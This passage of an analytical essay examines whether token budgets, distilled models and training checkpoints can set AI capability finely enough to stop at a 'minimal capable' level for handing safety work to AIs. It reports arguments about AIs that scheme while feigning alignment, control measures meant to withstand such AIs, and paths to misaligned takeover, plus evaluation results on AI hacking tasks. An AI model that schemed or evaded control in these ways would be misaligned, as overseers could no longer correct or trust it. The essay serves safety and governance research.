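# Reasoning budgets and distilled models as finer adjustments of AI capability

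## Why developers might want to set AI capability in small steps

Developers make large language models more capable mainly by training new ones, which takes months and can raise capability a lot at once. They can make finer adjustments by changing how much computation a model may spend on an answer, or by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Companies do both every day, mostly to save money, but these adjustments could also matter for safety. Some researchers expect to hand the work of making AI safe over to AI systems at some point. They want those systems to be only just capable enough for the job, but a new model might be much more capable than that.

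### How a model gets its capability

Training starts with a network whose internal numbers, called weights, are random. The network takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They then train the model on examples of good answers and, through reinforcement learning, on problems where a program or a person can score the result. The total number of arithmetic operations in this process is the model's training compute. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

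After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and it generates text one token at a time, with each new token requiring another pass through the network. The computation a trained model uses while working on a task is called inference compute, and people usually count it in tokens. A model that answers immediately uses few tokens, while a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it tries approaches and checks them, and this can run to many thousands of tokens. On hard problems, a longer chain of thought tends to give better answers, up to a point. A developer can therefore adjust what a model can do without changing its weights, using either a token budget (the most tokens the model may use) or an effort setting (a named level, such as low or high, that guides how freely the model uses tokens). Inference compute can substitute for some training compute, and researchers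 have tried to measure how much of one replaces a given amount of the other.

Distillation instead sets capability in the weights, by training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. These may be answers, whole chains of thought or the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. The student is usually smaller, cheaper to run and somewhat weaker. Developers choose the student's size, so they can train students of different sizes to get several levels of capability below the teacher's.

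### Steps, overshoot and checkpoints

AI capability rises in steps because developers commit to the model size, data and hardware for a large training run well in advance, then wait for the result. In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading company can't train its next big model until new data centres come online, and the run then takes about 150 days. The resulting jump in capability can be large. OpenAI's o1 scored 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and its successor o3 scored 25% within months, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The 25% figure predates o3's release and may overstate how well the released model performs, but even half of it would be about six times o1's score.

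Now suppose some job needs a capability of c\*, and one model generation after another falls short of it until one reaches c ≥ c\*. The overshoot is c − c\*, the capability the developer got without needing it. If the gap between generations is s, and c\* could lie anywhere in the gap, the overshoot averages s/2 and can come close to s. An adjustment that cuts the gap into n equal parts brings the worst case down to s/n, provided that it reaches all the way down to the previous generation. (Real capability isn't one number, and this causes trouble further on.)

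Developers see smaller steps in capability than outsiders do. During a training run, they regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly to protect against hardware failures. Each checkpoint is a working model, usually a little better than the one before. A developer who tests checkpoints during the run can stop early, or go back to an older one if the newest is too strong. In principle, that alone removes much of the overshoot.

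Using checkpoints this way takes some effort. A checkpoint from the early, text-predicting part of training hasn't yet been trained to reason and follow instructions, so the developer has to give it much of that training to find out what it could do. Skill at a particular task can also climb quickly between rounds of testing, and checkpoints help only if the developer kept them and tested them in time. The main attraction of a token budget, by comparison, is that the developer can change it in a moment, without retraining.

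### The argument for the minimal capable AI

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny gave the fullest case against using a more capable model than a job needs in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. By deferring, they mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, handling outside risks and making strategic decisions. An aligned AI is, roughly, one that pursues what its developers intend, including on work they can't check. Greenblatt and Stastny think deferring in a rush is very dangerous and would much rather have more time. If developers do have to rush, they want them to defer to AIs that are only a bit above the minimum capability for the job, and probably no smarter than top human experts.

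Greenblatt and Stastny worry most about scheming, where an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own aims. They expect weaker AIs to be less likely to scheme, and they would like the AIs they rely on to be as weak as possible at anything that helps misalignment go unnoticed, especially opaque reasoning, which happens inside the network and never appears as text. Even without scheming, people can oversee a less capable AI more easily on any given task, so it is easier to train it to do honest work on questions where nobody can check the answer. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that beyond some level, extra capability makes it harder to get good work of this kind, and that this level isn't far above the minimum needed.

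Weaker AIs are also easier to contain. If they turn out to be schemers, they have a harder time seizing power, though the two researchers don't put much hope in recovering once people have deferred to schemers. The benefit is clearer before that point. Misalignment may show up in the middle of training, or a developer may catch a model scheming and foolishly deploy it anyway, and in both cases a weaker model is easier to keep under control. Weaker models also do less damage if they are stolen or misused.

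The minimum capability may not be the best place to stop. If smarter AIs did the safety work more wisely, the best level would be where the risk from bad work falls as fast as the risk from scheming rises. Greenblatt and Stastny admit that nobody can estimate these two rates well now, and probably nobody will later. They lean toward the minimum partly because AI companies will make the decision, and those companies already want to keep scaling and could easily cite safety as the excuse.

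According to the Redwood Research essay, smarter AIs would not get the work done much sooner, because humans need at least a few months to work out how to defer to AIs safely, and faster AIs don't shorten those months. The human part is the bottleneck whether the AIs afterwards work 20 times or 500 times as fast as people.

The appeal to human bottlenecks holds if the job left for the AIs is short. A year of work at human speed takes 18 days at 20 times the speed and less than a day at 500 times, and neither matters much next to months of preparation. But twenty years of work takes a full year at the lower speed and about two weeks at the higher one, so the difference in speed matters. Greenblatt and Stastny picture projects worth a decade or two of human time, though at perhaps 50 times human speed, so human bottlenecks alone don't settle the matter. Their other answer, that the first AIs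 don't have to do the whole job, seems stronger. Those AIs can study, at their own speed, whether to hand over to something more capable, and people never have to make that jump themselves.

A harder problem for the plan is that the minimum capability it requires might already be very high. Strategy and conceptual research offer so little data that deferring may require an AI that learns from scarce evidence as efficiently as the best human experts. An AI that learned that efficiently could also train on far more experience than any human gets in a lifetime, and might soon be far beyond human level wherever data is plentiful. Greenblatt and Stastny guess, without much confidence, that deferring doesn't require such learning ability. Commercial training could have a similar effect. Companies train hardest on work that is easy to score, so models could become extraordinary at AI research well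 before they are any good at the parts of safety research that are harder to score. The AI is ready only when its weakest necessary skill is good enough, and by then its other skills may have overshot by a lot. Turning down a general setting wouldn't fix this, since it would presumably lower the weak skill too. Greenblatt and Stastny would rather train the lagging skills directly, and they accept some overshoot to do so, along with the added effort and risk.

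### Min-H AI and Max-C AI

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since named the target in an alignment roadmap that supplements *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to hold off superintelligence until 2040 and, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, spend a cautious decade on alignment first. The roadmap deals with a worse situation, in which one responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft and ask people to treat it as internal research notes.

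Min-H AI, or minimum handoff AI, is AI with enough general capability for a handoff, provided that it is also sufficiently aligned and developers have improved particular skills where necessary. It must at least be able to automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work. The term describes only capability, so a Min-H AI can be thoroughly misaligned. Max-C AI, or maximum controllable AI, is the most capable AI that developers can still manage with control techniques, which are precautions designed to work even against an AI that is trying to get around them. For more capable AI, these precautions either fail or are too burdensome for the work they allow.

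The default plan is to stop scaling general capability at Min-H, spend most of the lead there on making the AIs trustworthy, and then hand off. Stopping sooner would waste some of the lead, because weaker AIs speed up safety research less. Going further adds risk and may not speed up research much, since people would still have to understand the results before relying on them. Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to lie above Min-H but aren't sure. If they are right, there is a window between the two levels, but if the jump between generations is wider than that window, a single training run could take a company from below Min-H to above Max-C.

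Larsen's 80% interval for how much Min-H AI would speed up AI research runs from 5 to 100 times. Because the target window is so uncertain, very fine adjustments of capability are of limited use until there are better tests for when an AI has reached it.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to follow the plan. They predict that companies will scale past both Min-H and Max-C, and will hand off too late because they want to keep humans involved. People would then gradually lose control as they became too slow to follow events, without anyone having decided to give it up. Even if a company did follow the plan, they say, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. Finer adjustments wouldn't restrain a company that doesn't want to stop, since it can choose the highest setting.

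### Whether there is a level to aim at

Some critics think the search for a minimum is a mistake. Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, argued that the abilities people want from a safety researcher are the dangerous ones. An AI that outperforms top experts at AI research, and thinks for years of subjective time about what AIs want and why, will notice that its own goals differ from those of its developers, and may be able to act on that. If some level of capability is both useful and safe, Rogero wrote, it is a small target that current tools can't hit safely, and the leading companies would overshoot it.

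These complaints have different implications for small steps. If the sweet spot doesn't exist, smaller steps are useless, because every setting is either too weak to help or strong enough to be dangerous. If it exists but is narrow, a developer would need smaller steps to reach it. If companies won't stop there, the problem is their incentives.

The two sides are partly talking about different things when they argue over whether it exists. In the comments under the essay, Greenblatt agreed that AIs able to take over all safety work would be able to rebel successfully. But he argues that people may be able to align AIs at that level, which he thinks is much easier than aligning wildly superhuman ones. Rogero replied that nobody knows how to engineer specific goals into any AI, weak or strong, so aiming for a less capable one gains little. Their main disagreement is over whether weaker AIs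 are easier to align, and no experiment has settled it. If alignment gets harder as capability rises, any reduction in overshoot helps. If it is about equally hard everywhere above the useful level, a smaller overshoot mostly just makes the AI easier to contain.

In the same discussion, Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, suggested instead that developers might get useful work out of AIs that know they are misaligned by keeping them under control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety sweet spot" fits this hope better than it fits full deference. It is a zone where AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The zone can be wider for some kinds of safety work than for others, and better precautions widen it. Carlsmith isn't confident that we will get to use such a zone, especially for long, but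 he thinks any extra time from a slowdown would be most valuable there. He contrasts this with a view he attributes to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that humans, probably enhanced ones, must make radical progress on alignment before AI labour can safely help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes an older argument against lingering near human level. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, which Yudkowsky took as a warning that nothing holds AI near the human level. The example is a fair warning about speed, but it is weaker evidence that the levels in between are out of reach. AlphaZero did pass through them, and anyone who saved a checkpoint every hour would have had a range of players from beginner to superhuman. The hard part is knowing which level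 to use and not going beyond it.

For a developer who intends to stop at a particular capability level, the usefulness of reasoning budgets and distilled models depends on two things. First, they must cover the gap between one model generation and the next in steps small enough to land near the target. Second, they must set a level that the model won't exceed under the conditions it will meet in use. A lower score on one test isn't such a limit if the model could beat it when given more tokens.

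## Theories of trading training compute for inference compute

The better inference compute substitutes for training compute, the more of the gap between two model generations a token budget can fill. If a model can match its successor by using 200 times as many tokens, cutting the successor's tokens by a similar factor should bring it down to about the older model's level. Researchers usually state the exchange rate as the number of orders of magnitude of extra inference compute needed to make up for one order of magnitude less training compute.

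### Curves of equal capability

In an early measurement of this trade-off, Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Before each move, a search program used the network to look ahead, with a search tree of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9 × 9 board, a player with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, until the search was down to a single position.

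Jones was surprised that training and inference compute substitute for each other so easily, and concluded that this is probably because computation during a game only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across every possible position. A language model's chain of thought likewise deals with one question at a time.

On a graph with training compute along the bottom and inference compute up the side, both on logarithmic scales, the points with the same score form a curve. It slopes down to the right because a better-trained model needs less inference. On the left it turns straight up, because below some amount of training, no amount of inference reaches the score. On the right it flattens, because even a very well-trained model needs some inference. The curve looks like an L with a slanted corner, and training and inference compute can replace each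 other only along the slant. A higher score gives another such curve further up and to the right.

A formula from Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, produces this shape. They let a model with N parameters (its weights), trained on D tokens, make k attempts at each problem, and count a success if any attempt is right. The loss L, which is lower for better models, is the average of −log(probability of at least one success):

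L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The other letters are constants fitted to data. As k grows, the last term approaches zero but the others don't change, so extra attempts can't reduce a given model's loss below E + A/N^α + B/D^β. This limit produces the vertical arm of the L. An infinitely large model trained on unlimited data would still have a loss of E + G/k^γ, which produces the horizontal arm.

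Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 small models, none above 901 million parameters, on simple tasks. The vertical part of the curve is partly an artefact of the equation. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then k attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 for any p above zero. In principle, then, a model with some chance on every problem can eventually solve them all. But if p is one in a million, it takes about 700,000 attempts to get even odds, and somebody has to recognise the right answer among them, so for most purposes the problem is out of reach.

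### Estimates of the exchange rate

Two researchers at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, made the best-known estimates before reasoning models existed. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared several techniques, including search, repeated attempts and changes in model size, and gave a separate rule for each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training saved |
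|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or very specific skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts, such as coding and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row comes from extrapolating a scaling law to twice the range of its data, and Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in it. Where checking was resource-intensive, repeated attempts could reduce training compute by only one order of magnitude, and this required 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. They left chain of thought out of the calculations, partly because developers at the time either used it or didn't. Reasoning models have since made it adjustable, so it is now the technique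 that matters most for token budgets, but it has no 2023 estimate.

The exchange rate between training and inference compute can vary even within one game. When Villalobos and Atkinson extended Jones's Hex experiments, weak players needed a bit more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Near perfect play, 1.1 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced 1.6 of training compute, and at perfect play the tradeoff disappeared.

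*FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) reports another favourable trade, between checkpoints of one model. An early checkpoint of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, given eight attempts at each problem in the programming benchmark HumanEval, matched the finished model's single attempt. It used 8 times the inference compute but 92% less training compute, a reduction of about 13 times. However, the comparison counts a problem as solved if any of the eight attempts works, and the finished model did better when it also got eight. TinyLlama also trained on about 90 times as much text as the usual rule recommends for its size, so the last stretch of training probably added little.

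Whether such a trade saves money depends on how much people use the model. Amer and colleagues worked out that it pays as long as

inference tokens ≤ 6(1 − r)/(λ − 1) × training tokens,

where r is the fraction of the original training compute still spent and λ is how many times more each answer costs. With r = 0.4 and λ = 8, a model that would have trained on 3 trillion tokens breaks even at about 1.5 trillion tokens of use. A popular model soon passes that, so companies would rather train more and keep each answer cheap. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that widely deployed models would tend to run at low inference, and that the same models could do substantially more for anyone willing to pay. A model's ordinary setting may therefore be far from its highest.

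### The 2026 re-estimate

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* revisited the question using public test results that include reasoning models. Its main estimate is that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. To get this figure, Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute, averaged the ten best runs at each level of token use, and found how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

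However, the token counts imply 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14.4, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. A mistake in converting the 14-fold gap to orders of magnitude would explain the difference. The corrected figure is very close to Jones's result for Hex, a factor of 15, or 1.18 orders.

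Both numbers are rough. Each group spans half an order of magnitude, so models from two groups nominally ten times apart could differ in training compute by anywhere from 3 to 30 times. Training compute for most closed models is also an estimate. Models with more training compute are probably also newer on average and use better methods, which would explain some of their advantage.

Computation per token also depends on model size. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as it should under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, the less-trained model uses about a third as much computation per token. Its 14-fold disadvantage in tokens would then be only about 4.5-fold in computation. The token figure is useful for setting a token budget, but it needs this conversion before it is used to calculate chip or electricity needs.

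A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used about nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests AI agents, the smaller model gained more. Broadly, the larger model's advantage was greatest on the harder tests, where the smaller one couldn't make as much use of extra thinking.

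*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified system that draws several candidate answers and uses a reward function to choose one. With a good reward function and an easy enough task, drawing more candidates beats adding training data, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. This counts against using a weaker model with a large inference budget for alignment research, because much of that research is hard and has no reliable way to score the answers.

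### A worked example

Suppose the exchange rate is x, so that multiplying training by some factor F has the same effect as multiplying inference by F^x. At x = 1.4, a hundredfold range of inference covers a training difference of 100^(1/1.4), or about 27-fold. Villalobos and Atkinson put the step between GPT generations at about 100 times the training compute, and covering all of that would take a range of 100^1.4, or about 630-fold. The answers change a lot with the rate:

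| Exchange rate x | Training difference covered by 100× inference | Inference range needed for a 100× training difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100× | 100× |
| 1.16 | 53× | 210× |
| 1.4 | 27× | 630× |
| 1.5 | 22× | 1,000× |
| 2.0 | 10× | 10,000× |

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on AI governance, uses the 1,000-fold figure in *How well does RL scale* (2025) and credits it to Jones and Epoch AI. The figure fits the upper end of Epoch AI's range for reasoning tasks, but Jones's rate would give 225-fold (15 × 15).

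All of this assumes that the rate is constant over the whole range and that both models are on the sloped part of the curve. It also treats a new generation as only an increase in training compute. Real generations also bring better data and training methods, so the gap between them is wider than a 100-fold increase in compute suggests, and the range needed to fill it is larger.

The task must also stay the same. Models now use far more tokens than they did, partly because they take on larger tasks. Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from Redwood Research, separates this cause from inference scaling. A model that spends 50 times as many tokens writing a program 50 times as long hasn't substituted inference compute for training compute.

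### Previewing the next model

If more inference can substitute for more training, a developer might be able to learn what its next model will do before training it. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested in 2023 that safety researchers could use extra inference to anticipate capabilities that would later be widely available. After OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, a bolder version of this idea appeared online, which held that running the current model with 100 times the inference compute would show what a model with 100 times the training compute will be capable of.

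On this view, a new generation mostly makes existing abilities cheaper to use. Developers would first see each dangerous ability in a model they had already tested, running slowly and at great expense, rather than finding many at once when a new model finished training. Such a preview would be very valuable for the plan to stop at a minimal capable AI, because it could warn a company that its next training run would overshoot.

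If it takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to match one order of magnitude more training compute, then running a model with 100 times the inference compute previews a model trained with only about 27 times the compute.

One critic objected that no amount of inference would get GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to solve the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students. The reply was that GPT-2 was never trained in chain of thought, and that a model of the same size might do much better with that training. The critic thought such a model would need much more training compute and would no longer resemble GPT-2 in any useful sense. Both views are consistent with the L-shaped curve. GPT-2 lies to the left of the curve's upright arm for AIME, and teaching it to reason would move both the model and the arm. The objection is a strong one against previewing capabilities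 several generations ahead, but it is much weaker when the preview covers only one generation.

Another doubt came from human experience, since someone who fails to solve a problem in 20 years probably won't solve it in 40. Defenders answered that returns to inference are logarithmic, so doubling the time is a very weak test, and that no human has ever thought about a problem for a thousand years. This is fair, but it leaves open whether more time would still help at that scale.

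Critics also pointed out that there is no known way to convert benchmark scores into a measure of a model's ability to design a dangerous weapon or take over the world. The proponent thought more inference would tend to help with weapon design because it is a typical search problem, with a space of designs and criteria for accepting one. Evaluators could therefore ask the older model for a design and examine it in simulation without building it. This might work for abilities whose output is a document, but it works poorly for abilities that consist of acting in the world, because nobody should test whether a model seizes power by giving it 100 times its usual resources.

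The last objection was that a new architecture could depart from the scaling curve. The proponent had allowed that future designs might improve on current ones, but only by a constant factor. When performance rises with the logarithm of compute, however, a constant factor of 100 is an enormous jump, and no experiment on the old architecture would reveal it. Current scaling trends would then give a lower bound on the next model's capability but no upper bound.

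The preview is also less informative when the old model fails than when it succeeds. If the old model succeeds with a huge inference budget, its successor can very probably do the task too, which gives the developer a useful warning. If the old model fails, it may only have reached the point where more inference compute adds little, and its successor may be able to go further. A developer who wants to justify going ahead would be relying on this less informative result.

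### Many mediocre AIs

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (Finnveden, 2023) used the amount of compute needed for training to argue that AI would first change the world through large amounts of mediocre or specialised thinking. A model with p parameters needs kp operations to process a token, for some constant k. Under the Chinchilla rule, it trains on mp tokens, with m about 20, and training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model. Training therefore takes 3kmp² operations. If training lasts N seconds, the same chips can then produce 3mp/N tokens per second.

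This number grows with the size of the model. For 10¹⁴ parameters and a year of training, it comes to about 200 million tokens per second. A more cautious calculation, based on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of 2023, gave about 23 million, enough to run roughly half a million copies at 50 tokens per second each.

With so many copies available, AI research would already be more than fully automated by the time one token was as useful as one second of a human researcher's thinking. AIs should overtake humans before then by thinking for a long time, splitting up work and trying many solutions. Finnveden expected such AIs to be easier to align than equally productive ones that make large leaps inside the network, because people could follow each small written step. The harder alignment problem would arrive soon afterwards, so the easier period would help only if people used it to gain more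 time or make progress on alignment.

The argument assumes that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence, meaning that the work lies on the slanted part of the curve. If they can't, Finnveden noted, humans might dominate AI research until the AIs finally "get it" and then overtake everyone by a huge margin.

A later reviewer of the essay observed that extra inference can make a model qualitatively better, so "lots of mediocre thinking" might be the wrong description. Finnveden replied that very long thinking still counts, and that most of the safety benefits probably survive. But the hope that people could follow a model's reasoning had weakened, because OpenAI's o3 may have had a lot of training that rewarded whole chains of thought for their results, and such training could teach a model to reason in ways people can't follow.

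### Using inference to train the next model

Everything so far concerns inference used on a user's task. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) contrasts this with inference that a company uses within its own training programme. The two have very different effects on how adjustable a model is.

When companies gain capability by spending more compute at deployment instead of in training, that capability stays expensive to use. If each answer takes 100 times the compute, a company can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips, which reduces the abundance Finnveden described. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers. Ord pointed out that researchers could then study them before they transformed society, though this period might be short because costs for a given capability tend to fall quickly. A limit on tokens would also limit what these systems could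 do.

In the other route, the company lets a model think at length, trains a new model to give the same answers without the long thinking, and repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. The finished program had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best humans were in the low 3,000s. Switching off the search still weakened the program greatly, but training had raised its play without search from random moves to a professional level. If language models improve in the same way, each round of training increases the capability that remains when a token budget limits the model's thinking.

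The rounds can be small. Ord calculates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 of them, and each would give a company another checkpoint to stop at. In October 2025 Ord thought it unclear whether the method would work for language models. The writer Gwern, commenting on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), was more confident, and thought much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor. Gwern reads Jones's curves as showing that search raises performance immediately, but that the gains soon level off and a smarter model is then needed to improve the search.

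Reinforcement learning complicates the trade between training and inference compute because it changes how much a model can gain from inference. Ord argues in *How well does RL scale* that the main benefit of reinforcement learning so far has been to let models use longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. This widens the range of possible token budgets. By Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

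Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions that figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and because better algorithms can steepen the curve. It also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. This kind of training moves the upright arm of the L-shaped curve, and an exchange rate measured beforehand doesn't show how far.

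### What the curves imply about step size

Ord reports that scores on reasoning-heavy tests commonly climb from about 20% to 80% as inference grows a hundredfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 30 percentage points for each factor of ten, 9 for a doubling, and a little over 1 for a 10% increase in tokens. Small adjustments are therefore easy in principle, and noise in the tests would probably hide anything finer. Large adjustments are harder, because at most of the exchange rates above, a hundredfold cut in inference is equivalent to less than one generation.

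Capability may not change as smoothly as the score. Jones saw no sudden jumps in Hex, but warned that this might be because the game's rules are so simple. A benchmark averages over many problems, so its score can rise gradually even when a single doubling of compute takes the model from failing to succeeding at one important skill. If alignment research depends on a few such skills, a small change in the budget could take a model from useless to adequate for that research, or past the level at which a developer meant to stop.

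Researchers also can't use these theories to find where extra inference compute stops making up for less training if nobody knows how to score the task. GPQA has an answer key, so researchers can measure how many tokens a model needs to reach 70%. Alignment research has no answer key, so a developer whose model keeps failing at it can't tell from these curves whether to raise the reasoning budget or train a better model.

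## Experiments that vary the token budget of a fixed model

Most of the exchange rates above come from comparing different models. A more direct test is to give one model more and more tokens on the same tasks and record when it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done this with budgets far larger than usual.

### The design of the main study

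McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The study centred on six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six attempted five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (12 of its hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE; expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical advice, compared with criteria that doctors wrote).

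The other two benchmarks reuse earlier AISI data on hacking. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and find hidden text. Five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The newest of these models was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

Each model made five separate runs at each task. The cap per run was 5 million tokens on HLE, 10 million on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and HealthBench, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. No model can fit that much text in its context window, so whenever the working text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. In the core experiment, each call to a model had the same limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens, so the experiment varied how long a model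 could keep working but not how long it could think before each action.

On the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues ran everything under two conditions, with five runs in each. Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. With "oracle" feedback, it was told whether the answer was right, or on HealthBench how many points it had earned. The model could submit up to 999 times, but a second model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

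A run counted as a success from its first correct submission onward, even when the model received no feedback. On HealthBench, a run kept its best score. The curves therefore never fall, and they include correct answers that the model later abandoned. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. The curves are a reasonable guide to what a user could get if something else, such as a test suite, picks out the correct answer.

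The low end of these curves also needs care, because the scores at small budgets come from the early part of long runs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, points out in a note on metrics of ability that this isn't the same as giving an agent a small budget from the start. A model that knows its budget is small might plan differently and hurry, and so do better than the curve suggests. A developer who uses such a curve to choose a token cap could then end up with a more capable system than expected.

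### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if the score is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the largest budget. They measure this over the last doubling of the budget, so a flat curve gains less than 0.3 points from that doubling. They also compare each main benchmark's largest budget with the top of the range that other evaluators normally use. In the table below, the gain per tenfold increase is the measured gain divided by the number of factors of ten between the two budgets.

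| Benchmark | Budgets compared | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | At the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | about 9 | all six models still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | about 1 | mixed, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | about 12 | the two oldest models flat, newer ones mostly rising |
| HLE | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | about 6 | without feedback, all flat but Opus 4.6 |
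| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | about 0.1 | all six flat, and already flat by 16,000 |
| Capture-the-flag | up to 50M | – | – | all ten models still rising |
| The Last Ones | up to 100M | – | – | three of five still rising |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little left to gain. That fits SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench's gain was small mostly because its budget rose by only about 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, its curve is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's. Performance on the software benchmarks also rises strongly at lower budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that it rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

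All of these slopes are much gentler than the 30 points per tenfold increase that Ord found typical of reasoning tests. This helps with fine adjustment, because at 12 points per tenfold increase, halving the budget lowers the score by under 4 points. However, the gains differ widely between models, with a spread of about 11 points around the average gain on FrontierMath and 10 around the average on HLE.

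The two flat curves on The Last Ones have opposite causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in that test, seems to have got stuck early, while Mythos Preview's curve levelled off because the model was already completing most of the attack.

A flat curve can also mean that the model stopped producing new answers. Without feedback, over 90% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer, with plenty of tokens left. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs ran out of tokens. Feedback can keep a model searching. On HLE, the chance to resubmit added 25 points when the model was told which answers were wrong, but only 9 when it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues ran all the models with one simple program and regard their results as a conservative lower bound on what extra tokens can do.

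### Hacking tasks

AISI has more data on hacking than on any other kind of task. Before the main study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reported that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Models from before November 2025 gained less from large budgets, but newer ones could productively use 10 to 50 times the tokens that evaluators usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even with a cap of 50 million, a run cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

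AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which here means how long a skilled human would take on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. On hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the gap between model generations. AISI had estimated, from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens, that the frontier horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold difference in horizon is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress. Measured at 50 million tokens, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, so the same difference represents about 8 months. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six months after Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 three months after that. On hacking tasks, a twentyfold cut in tokens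 should therefore reduce a model's capability by more than the gap between one release and the next. This is more encouraging than the estimates for a step the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4, mainly because companies now release models in smaller steps.

### Budgets and model generations on one network

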